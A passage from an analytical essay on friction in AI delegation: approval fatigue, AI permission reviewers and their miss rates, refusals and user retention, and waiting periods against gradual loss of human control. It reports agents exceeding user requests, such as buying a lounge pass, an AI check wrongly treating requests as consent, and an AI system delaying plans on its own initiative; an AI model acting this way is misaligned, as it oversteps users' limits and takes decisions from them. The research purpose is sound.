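Fatigue is another explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired. A product that offers "always allow" after several approvals can turn approvals given out of fatigue into a standing permission.

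*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Accident reports show that automatic approval can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does.

### Handing the review to another AI

Anthropic's response was "auto mode", which it launched in March 2026 and made the default for new sessions on several plans that August. The mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead automatically, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. A second AI model checks everything else, including most commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't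 use them to argue for approval. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It does far better than a tired human, but it also removes the human from most decisions. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

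Other companies have kept people involved but changed their role. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, uses a plain confirmation for simple actions and hands control back to a person when they need to change the details or add information.

### Which remedies hold up

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe, because a reviewer on the three-hundredth request will approve something that a fresh reviewer would catch. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which showing people a message more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

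But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending and deleting.

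The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that set them blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Eighteen actions are also too few to test the fatigue that builds up over hundreds.

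Telling people what an action will do has stronger support. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one case, the user had said an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file. The request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the agent had built the file from raw invoice data.

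| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

(From Hossain and colleagues.)

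Most of the improvement came from the added information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People took twice as long as with the short description and rejected slightly more harmless requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so people had good reason to keep reading. They might soon stop if only one in a thousand were unsafe.

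Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a command, though users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they see a danger.

Changing a prompt's appearance slows habituation but doesn't stop it. In the app-store experiment, obedience fell by 11 percentage points over three weeks when the warning's appearance changed, and by 32 points when it stayed the same. Since habituation spreads between similar messages, reserving one distinctive design for important requests may work better than varying the look of all of them.

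The last remedy is to require an answer that people can't give by reflex. Extra clicks are a weak way to do this. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks to get past a certificate warning also made the third. Felt and colleagues credit extra steps with improving obedience by 2 to 15%, depending on how complex the step is. Delays can also become less effective, since users of the app one sec turned back less often over time even though they had chosen to be interrupted. A better question would be specific to the request, such as what amount the employee expected to pay. But people can answer carelessly, as the participant who padded an AI prompt with single letters did, and a question that takes real thought is tolerable only if it is rare.

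### Choosing which requests to interrupt

If prompts must be rare, something has to decide when to show one. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, q the chance that the user will catch the harm if asked, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of the interruption. A prompt is worth showing if

p·q·L > c.

If one request in a thousand would cause a loss of 5,000, a confirmation prompt prevents an average loss of 0.85 per request when users catch 17% of problems, but only 0.25 when they catch 5%. Each unnecessary prompt also makes users less likely to catch a real problem when a later prompt appears.

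The system therefore has to estimate p and L well. Anthropic published error rates for an early version of its two-stage automatic check, in which a fast filter flags anything suspicious and a slower check re-examines it. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical workload of 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous.

| Method | False alarms | Dangerous actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
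|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Fast filter only | about 850 | 9.3 | 1% |
| Both stages | about 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

The second stage spares people about 800 interruptions but misses one additional dangerous action. The 17% miss rate used in the last row comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

If the system asked the user about each flagged action instead of blocking it, protection would again depend on the user. Someone who caught only 17% of the dangers, as the testers did early in their sessions, would stop 1.4 of the ten. People might read a rare prompt more carefully, especially if it looked different from ordinary ones, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

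A system can also ask the user when it is unsure, but this doesn't catch errors it makes with high confidence. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do. Under a simulated rule of "never", it failed to stop 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. In the remaining misses, the classifier was confident but wrong.

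In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the check would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Because of this error, no prompt appeared, though the user could have settled the matter in seconds.

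## Whether friction drives users away

A well-chosen question does no good if the user has already moved to a product that doesn't ask it. A firm that must wait three days before an AI system takes over its payments can accept the wait or evade it, perhaps by handing over one supplier at a time if only large requests trigger the delay. It can also take the job to a rival product, which is called user defection.

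Few studies measure whether friction drives users away. Most ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, and people often keep using products they complain about. The experiments on AI tools found only weak evidence that people dislike the most effective designs, and the participants had little chance to leave. Usage records can show users evading friction, as they did when Claude Code's users switched off its permission checks. Only records that follow customers over time, such as card payments, show whether they left, and those records seldom show why.

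### How people rate a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate eight chatbot answers each. Participants read a question and imagined asking it with a given motive. One question asked for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to offend people. Four of the eight answers were complete, and the other four were deliberately incomplete, each in a different way.

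| Answer | What the chatbot did | Helpfulness | Frustration | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | gave specific information | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | gave a vague answer without admitting it | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | declined and explained why | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | declined and offered something related | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
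| Flat refusal | declined | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

(Ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the regression results of Zheng and colleagues.)

Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. It lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by 1.2 points relative to a full answer, while a flat refusal lowered it by 3.0 points. The motive participants imagined made almost no difference to their ratings.

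This doesn't directly support friction, because partial compliance differs from a delay, even though both are compromises between serving and refusing. A firm that waits three days gets everything it asked for and knows about the wait from the start, whereas partial compliance gives the user less and hides the omission. Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with reasons, probably because they couldn't see what was missing. Some of its advantage may therefore come from concealment, which an announced wait can't offer. Concealment would also be hard if a firm asked for its invoices to be paid, because it would notice if it received only general remarks about accounting software.

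Ratings depended most on whether participants felt the answer matched their expectations. A provider might therefore reduce annoyance by telling customers about a wait well before they need the function. However, participants judged the match just after reading the answer, so some may have said it matched because they liked it.

Providers also can't count on users valuing caution. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate. Refusals also didn't lead them to consider the system's answers more accurate. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. If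 the same holds for friction, a good explanation might make an occasional wait acceptable but would help little if the product interrupted people often.

### What people do after a refusal

AI models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and grant a nearly identical one from somebody else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment, comparing what users did next in public logs of conversations with 15 models. In seven of the 13 most precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

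People who send risky requests tend to stop early whatever the answer is, so refused users should be compared with users who made similar requests. Koala-13b users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. The largest adjusted effect was 17 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13 points for the November 2023 version and 10 points for the January 2024 version. These models are all old, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers, so the effects may not be the same size for today's customers.

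The length of a refusal may matter too. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced continued use by 17 points and long ones by 10. But the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of requests, so length may not explain the gap.

In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, refused users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue, although the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Many of them were trying to get round the refusal. Excluding blank messages, 78% of their next messages repeated or escalated the request. Users also commonly sent a blank message, which made the model try again and often produced the answer it had just withheld. Users who continue may therefore be trying to evade the refusal, while those who stop may have accepted it, left for an unrelated reason or switched to a rival chatbot. Researchers can't tell which from the logs,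 so a 17-point drop in further messages doesn't measure how many customers were lost.

Kireyev also cites a study that followed a banking chatbot's users for longer. About 45% of long-term departures came after a single unsuccessful exchange, and 90% came after three or fewer. This suggests that some people give up quickly, but it doesn't show how many stayed after the same experience. A chatbot that fails to understand a banking question is also different from one that understands a request and asks the customer to wait.

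### How easily customers switch

Customers of AI companies switch readily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied American card payments to the major providers up to April 2026. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45% of paying customers remained after a year, which at a steady rate means losing roughly 6 to 13% of those remaining each month. Switching rose around major model releases, and consumers had much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general. A customer who leaves over friction is therefore more likely to switch to another AI system than to go without one.

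None of this shows that friction makes people leave. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card records don't show why people choose a tool and omit free users and company accounts. Companies may switch less readily because they must consider security, administrative controls and the cost of training staff. Because so many consumers leave anyway, a provider that introduced a three-day wait could estimate its effect only by comparing customers who had the wait with similar customers who didn't.

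CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, by contrast, cites PNC Bank data as evidence that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier". Both findings could be true, since retention can improve and still be low.

The evidence that an extra step can lose customers is clearer in other subscription businesses. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer has to decide whether to renew any subscriptions charged to the old one. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found much higher cancellation rates in the months when cards were replaced for all ten subscriptions they studied. They attribute this to inattention, which they estimate raises sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%. Many of these customers were paying for something they no longer wanted, and the extra step made them notice. A provider that adds friction to renewing or logging in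 should therefore expect to lose customers. A wait before one powerful function is less likely to have that effect, because it interrupts people who are actively using the product.

The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collects forum posts by programmers, several of whom said they had cancelled AI coding tools and moved to competitors. One complaint was that a model refused and lectured them while using up their paid allowance, but the reasons they gave for switching were mainly prices, unannounced model changes and unreliable apps. The same site's *'I'll Simply Cancel'* (2026) reports that about three weeks later, when Anthropic restricted Claude to adults, several people wrote that they would cancel rather than prove their identity. They may not have done so, and an identity check takes away privacy as well as time. Users in the same collection praised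 Cursor, a coding tool, for repeatedly prompting them about a privacy setting instead of silently switching it on. People seem to mind an interruption less when they can see that it protects them.

It is also hard to tell from companies' own decisions how many users friction drove away. WhatsApp has kept its forwarding limits for years, although Telegram allows far larger groups. Twitter dropped its quote-tweet screen because few people added comments, but the fall in sharing must also have been unwelcome to a company that depends on activity.

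### Ratings favour the provider that doesn't interfere

Even if few customers leave, friction may look like a failure in the measures that providers use to improve their products. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts an interaction as disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Since a single conversation seldom shows a person's values or what they did next, the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, which another AI model rated as none, mild, moderate or severe in each conversation.

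According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives and government agents were following them. The figure was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

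These cases are only loosely related to delegation of control. A manager who has an AI system pay invoices may lose influence over the payments without acting against any personal value, and Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. Users ask for both, however. People asked Claude what to do or told it to write a message for them, then usually accepted the result with little resistance.

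To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than average. Approval was well below average when the text suggested that users had acted on Claude's advice and that the action or value judgement conflicted with their own values, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

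This is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it may appear, because the researchers did not ask the same people to rate a conversation twice. They also often identified the harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up.

Still, the findings suggest why ratings would penalise a provider that adds friction. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people ask an AI system for an angry message to a relative. If the system writes it at once, 80 approve, and the next day 20 regret sending it. If the system first asks them to reread the relative's last message, 65 approve and 10 regret sending it. Because users don't rate messages they never sent, the provider sees the 15 lost approvals but not the 10 regrets it prevented.

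Refusals also hurt a model in public comparisons. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. The analysis did not adjust for differences between the requests, but a provider that wants a high ranking has little reason to adjust for them either.

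The penalty need not carry over into training. Developers often train AI systems with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people are expected to like them. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best answer to each. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. The model had also been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness, so the bias in users' ratings did not clearly carry over, but using the model did not make disempowering answers less likely either.

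### When friction prevents more than refusal

If customers who leave simply give the job to another provider's AI system, a strict policy can prevent fewer handovers than a mild one. Let x be the share of customers who leave because of a policy, and a the share of those who stay and are deterred. The policy then prevents

(1 − x)·a

of the handovers. With a refusal a is 1, since nobody who stays can go ahead.

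Suppose 80% of customers go elsewhere after a refusal, while 10% go elsewhere because of a three-day wait and the wait deters 30% of the rest. Refusal then prevents 20% of the handovers, and the wait prevents 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. But if only 60% go elsewhere after a refusal, refusal prevents 40%, well above the 27% for the wait. With these figures for the wait, refusal is the worse policy only if it drives away more than 73% of customers.

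| Assumption | Refusal prevents | Friction prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 27% |
| 60% leave over a refusal | 40% | 27% |
| The wait deters only 5% of those who stay | 20% | 4.5% |
| 30% of those it would deter evade the wait | 20% | 19% |
| A quarter of those who leave drop the plan | 40% | 29.5% |

(Each row changes one assumption in the starting case. All numbers are invented.)

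The third row may be the most realistic for a firm that wants to save two salaries, because a wait does little to change a lasting motive. In the last row, some of the customers who leave drop the plan instead of delegating elsewhere. If just over one in ten do so, refusal does better than friction in the starting case. The argument for friction therefore holds only if nearly every refused customer finds another provider. The weak loyalty that Egan and colleagues found makes this plausible for ordinary consumers, but a firm that would have to retrain its staff might give up.

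No study gives values of x and a for handovers. Kireyev's 3 to 17 points can't be used for x, which should count jobs that go elsewhere, whether or not the customer cancels. Many people pay for more than one AI service. A firm could keep one provider's service for everyday work and use a rival's only to handle payments. The first provider would lose almost no revenue, but the policy would still have failed. A low cancellation rate therefore doesn't show that friction prevented any handovers.

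The comparison also changes with repetition. Suppose that customers who accept one refusal never leave over later ones, but 10% of the remaining customers leave each time they have to wait. Refusal continues to prevent 20% of handovers. Friction prevents 27% the first time, 24% the second, 22% the third and just under 20% the fourth. A provider that wants to keep its influence should use friction only for a few important decisions.

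Some handovers are sensible, so preventing the most handovers does not necessarily do the most good. Refusal blocks even the sensible ones for customers who stay. Friction lets determined customers go ahead, though their plans may still be bad.

### Rules that bind every provider

Competition makes it hard for one provider to add friction alone. Two providers might each have 1,000 business customers and impose a three-day wait. If one customer in ten minds the wait enough to switch, either provider could gain up to 100 customers by dropping it while the other keeps it. If both drop it, neither gains customers and the protection is gone. A rule that binds both removes this incentive and lets a provider that wants to be careful do so without losing business to the other.

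A common rule lowers x in the formula. If only 5% of customers can find a provider outside the rule, friction prevents 28.5% of handovers instead of 27%, while refusal prevents 95% instead of 20%. The rule helps refusal far more than friction because friction was already losing few customers. But if every provider has to refuse, the result is a ban, which also stops the firms that would have benefited. Under a common rule, friction's ability to keep customers hardly matters, and the best argument for it is that it does not stop those firms.

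A common rule doesn't stop users from switching to a provider it doesn't cover. Gun waiting periods had no significant effect within 50 miles of a state without one, and anyone with an internet connection can reach a foreign AI provider. A firm can also download an open model and run it on its own computers. A law could instead bind the customer, much as a handgun buyer's home-state waiting period applies even to a gun ordered from another state. For example, it could require a firm to wait before automating its payments, whichever AI system it uses. Regulators would then have to inspect far more firms than there are AI providers, which would be practical only for large firms or for industries such as banking that already have inspectors.

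A rule must also define what counts as a handover. If it covers only complete control over payments, firms will automate 95% of them and have an employee click through the rest. A common rule prevents customers from defecting to a competitor, but they can still complain to their representatives, who can weaken or repeal it. American homebuyers resented their 12-day wait so much that Congress eventually weakened it.

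### Friction that customers choose

People are less likely to leave a product over a delay they asked for, and many users of the app one sec kept it for months. People may also want an AI system to check with them, since participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" when they set their own rules.

Voluntary friction affects only the customers who choose it. If 20% of customers choose it and it deters half of them, it prevents only 10% of handovers, even if nobody leaves. The customers who choose it are probably more cautious than the rest, so some would have held back anyway. They can also change their minds when they are most tempted, as some users of one sec seem to have done. A provider could guard against this by letting customers tighten their settings immediately but making them wait three days to loosen them. Even then, voluntary friction helps people keep their own resolutions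 but does little about the combined effect of everyone else's handovers.

Companies may even pay for friction if a provider sells it as a control. Many firms already require two people to approve a large payment. A finance director who worries about forged invoices might well choose an AI system that can't gain new powers without a three-day wait and a second signature. Managers who find the wait annoying didn't buy the product and can't cancel the contract, though some may avoid the wait by using a personal account with another AI service.

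The director will pay for protection against the firm's own mistakes, such as fraud or an error that an auditor would find. But if automating payments is safe and profitable for the firm, the director has no reason to pay for a delay that benefits only the rest of society, and would want the provider to switch it off.

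## Slowing decisions that hand control to AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect most people to act like a finance director who switches off a waiting period because it benefits only the rest of society. They argue that people can lose influence even if nobody acts foolishly. Once AI systems make decisions faster and better than staff, a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind its rivals, and those who resist are eventually replaced by those who don't. States face similar pressure from other states.

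The loss is easy to miss because much of people's influence comes only from others needing them. In the firm that wants its AI system to approve all payments, the two employees who now check invoices can refuse to release one that looks improper, or mention it to an auditor. Nobody planned to give them this power. They have it because the firm can't pay its suppliers without them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and to taxpayers. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and so can listen to them less.

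Handovers also tend to last. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, so after a few years there may be nobody who can take the job back. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

The competitive pressure to remove human oversight depends on how much the oversight costs. Suppose the two employees cost 100,000 a year in a firm with sales of 50 million. That is 0.2% of sales, which would ruin very few firms. But a firm that kept people on a hundred such tasks would spend 20% of its sales on them, and rivals could easily undercut it. For the two employees, a three-day wait would cost the firm only about 820 in delayed savings, once. Firms facing competition can therefore keep this kind of friction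 much more easily than permanent human review, though such a small cost also gives them little reason to change their plans.

### Which decisions to slow

Most requests to an AI system give it no lasting authority. If the manager asks it to pay one invoice, its authority ends with the payment. Friction makes more sense when a request gives the system standing authority, because that one request settles thousands of later decisions. If the firm makes 50 payments each working day, the request covers about 12,500 payments a year. An interruption that would be absurd before every payment is small when it happens once for all of them.

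Removing a human reviewer can justify a waiting period even if the AI system takes on no new tasks. Suppose the system already prepares every payment and an employee only clicks to release the money. Removing that click removes the last person in the process who could object, even though it changes little on an ordinary day, especially if the employee stopped reading the invoices long ago.

The third kind of decision to slow is a step that is hard to reverse, which in this case may happen outside the software. The firm can restore the old payment permissions in a minute, but that doesn't help if it has already dismissed both employees. An AI system that handles payments may have no information about the dismissals. Friction built into the software can therefore slow the change in permissions, but it can't slow the dismissals that make that change hard to reverse.

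### A procedure for the payments request

Applied to the firm's request, deliberate friction could work like this:

1. The software detects that the request would let the AI system release money without a person.
2. It shows the manager what the firm would be giving up.
3. The system starts checking invoices and preparing payments at once, while the two employees still release the money.
4. Three working days pass. The finance director and the two employees receive notice of the plan on the first day.
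5. The finance director, who did not make the request, has to approve it. If there is no answer, nothing changes.
6. The authority ends after a year unless the firm renews it. The firm can also end it at any time, without a wait or a form.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, recommends recording what an AI system may do in a fixed format, with fields for the tools it may use, the most it may spend and the time its permission ends. Ordinary software could compare a new record with the old one and start the procedure when a spending limit or a required approval disappears, without guessing at the manager's motives. No study has tested how well software can detect handovers, and Yan's classifier missed some of the tools it should have blocked. To catch a firm that hands over payments one supplier at a time, the software should track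 the share of all payments that the system already releases alone.

The second step has better support. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them the facts and stated the consequence. But those requests were for single actions with a right answer, which a handover doesn't have. The notice would probably work best with facts from the firm itself, such as how many invoices the two employees stopped last year. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further: several AI models would disagree openly, with one as a devil's advocate, so that the user has to settle the argument. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no trial of it.

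Starting the reversible part immediately should make the wait easier to accept, but no study shows that it does. It also lets the firm watch the system at work, although three days is a short test. If the system would wrongly approve one invoice in a thousand, the firm has only a 14% chance of seeing such an error in three days, or 150 payments. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 payments, or 12 weeks. A firm that wants to learn from the wait should therefore base its length on the number of payments checked, which makes the wait more like an engagement gate.

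Starting early may also make the waiting period less effective, because people seem to stick to a decision once they have acted on it. By Thursday the firm has connected its accounts and the employees have got used to the new arrangement, so reversing the decision feels like a loss.

The gun studies are the best evidence that waiting a few days can prevent some rash acts, but they don't show that three days, or any other period, improves a business decision. A timer can also run out before people have thought much about the task, as the essay experiment by Su and colleagues suggested. The notice to colleagues therefore matters more than the number of days, because it gives somebody a reason to think about the decision during the wait. In an emergency, such as both employees falling ill, the firm could give the system authority immediately for one week, with a low limit on each payment.

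The fifth step combines a fresh yes with a second person's judgement. If a fresh yes is required, the plan lapses unless someone cares enough to confirm it, as in the opt-in rules that Harrison and Hoeppner propose for sales. The experiment with the app one sec also supports asking again, since an explicit offer to turn back changed behaviour more than a delay did. But both examples concern one person deciding twice, and none of the experiments on AI tools tested a second person. The benefit of adding one depends on whether that person thinks independently. If the manager and the director would each independently reject 30% of bad plans, together they would reject 51%, but the figure stays at 30% if the director signs whatever the manager has signed.

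The best evidence for the last step comes from subscriptions, which customers cancelled much more often when a new bank card made them decide again whether to keep paying. That finding applies best to permissions that a firm has stopped thinking about. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in the 2025 document, which required every agreed set of permissions to include a shutdown timer. When the timer ran out, the model would stop acting until someone confirmed new permissions.

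Approving renewals can also become a habit. A firm that has delegated 40 tasks must answer 480 questions a year if it renews each one monthly, nearly two each working day, but only 40 if it renews them yearly. The firm also needs a workable alternative to renewing. If nobody else can still pay the suppliers, the director will renew without reading. Having employees approve the payments themselves for one week a year would keep them able to do it, although it would use up some of the savings from delegating.

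### If the reason for delegating doesn't fade

The main objection to this procedure is that a wait does little to weaken a lasting motive, such as saving two salaries. Competition may strengthen that motive, because the firm's rivals are making the same savings. If 1,000 firms a year hand over their payments to AI and each waits three days first, only about eight fewer firms will have done so by any given date than without the wait.

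A delay can give other people time to act, but how long they need depends on who they are. Three days may be enough for a finance director, but many boards meet only a few times a year, and regulators can take years to write a rule. A longer wait helps only if someone who can object hears about the plan. German law, for example, already requires employers who plan to use AI in work processes to inform the works council, which represents staff, in good time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from AI to spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, so a long delay gives those firms time to act too.

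Renewal and limits on pace offer stronger replies, because they can change how many handovers are in force and not only when each one starts. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that each year a share a of the firms whose employees still approve payments gives the job to an AI system, and a share b of the firms that have already done so takes it back. The share of firms with automatic payments then settles at

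a / (a + b).

The table assumes that a is 30% and that no firm has automatic payments at the start.

| Policy | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction, and no firm turns back | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| A wait that deters one firm in ten each year | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Yearly renewal, 5% turn back | 76% | 85% | 86% |
| Yearly renewal, 30% turn back | 49% | 50% | 50% |
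| At most 5% of all firms may hand over each year | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The wait deters some firms but achieves little, because they can ask again the following year. Renewal changes the long-run result only to the extent that firms reverse the handover. If automatic payments save money and work well, few firms will, and 5% may be optimistic. The share could also shrink as people lose the skills needed to take the work back. Renewal therefore seems more likely to end neglected or disappointing handovers than profitable ones.

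A limit on pace works whatever the motive, much as a forwarding limit slows even people who are certain that a story is true. It also gives people years instead of days. But it only slows the overall shift to AI control, and every firm in the example still ends up with automatic payments unless somebody uses that time.

Such a limit would be hard to run. A provider could allow each customer one new standing authority a month, but a customer could get around this by buying a second provider's service. A limit on total handovers would need a regulator to count them and decide which firms go first. Governments limit fishing in a similar way, by setting a total catch by weight and dividing it up. But there is no agreed unit for counting handovers, and firms would have a strong incentive to understate theirs.

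### Who may impose a wait

An AI system that delays a request on its own initiative also takes a decision away from people. Each delay would be small and sensible, as are the handovers that Kulveit and colleagues describe and that the delays are meant to slow. If AI systems decided case by case which plans to delay, people would be giving up control over that choice to protect their control over other decisions.

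*Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related worry. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity as a goal of their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey by its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This objection is much stronger against a wait meant to limit the combined effect of many handovers than against one that protects the firm handing over control from its own mistake, because the first kind of wait is justified only by a view about what is good for society.

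In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann insists that AI systems are tools without a will of their own. On that view, the company that wrote the rule is exercising control. This makes it clearer whom to hold responsible, but a few AI providers would still decide how quickly thousands of other firms may reorganise their work.

Frischmann's work with Susan Benesch of Harvard suggests a partial answer. They compare friction in digital products to limits on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night that applies whatever the speaker has to say. A waiting period for handovers could work the same way, starting whenever a request would remove the last human approval, no matter who makes it. The AI system would not judge the plan, and customers could read the rule before buying the product. The drawback is that good plans would be delayed as long as bad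 ones.

A wait is easiest to justify if the firm chose it or a legislature required it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, allows the first. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for their users, and Claude should generally follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. An accounting-software company could therefore add the three-day wait and the second approval to its own product.

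### When the handover would have helped

Delay can also do harm. Suppose letting an AI system start treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would save one more patient a month in each hospital. If doctors waited three days before giving it that authority, an average of about 0.1 more patients would die per hospital, or about 100 across 1,000 hospitals. Like the harm from handovers, the harm from delays adds up across cases but is hard to see in any one of them. Anthropic makes a similar, more general point when it writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

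In the payments case, waiting does much less harm. If the AI system would catch 90% of forged invoices and the employees catch 60%, keeping the employees in charge for three more days lets through an average of 0.045 extra forgeries, assuming one forgery per thousand payments. At 5,000 per forgery, the expected loss is 225. Whether a wait is worthwhile therefore depends on the task, and a single rule for all handovers would be too strict for some hospitals or too lax for some firms.

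If a delay could lead to deaths, it is better to give the AI system authority immediately and have that authority expire on a set date. Patients benefit from the first day, and the hospital still has to review the results before renewing it. A hospital that overlooks the renewal could lose a system its patients need, so it should receive several reminders well before the date, and someone should be responsible for answering them.

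### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's 2025 rules were closer to deliberate friction than to plain compliance or refusal. They required a model and its user to agree on which goals the model could pursue, what it could spend and when it had to stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and the model first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. In another, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them. OpenAI also warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything.

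These rules protect the user from surprises, but they don't protect a firm from a manager who knows what they are asking for, because the person who set the limits may also widen them without anyone else's approval. OpenAI also gives businesses that build on its models broad freedom, trusting that those that restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Kulveit and colleagues see that competition as the main force behind gradual disempowerment.

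In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address, within the limits of human intent and oversight.

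*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the new version that show how far that judgment may go. A model should consider how users might respond to facts they have overlooked or to a chance to think more carefully. It can, for example, point out that they may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This guidance fits the second step of the payments procedure well, but it counts against imposing a wait that the firm never chose.

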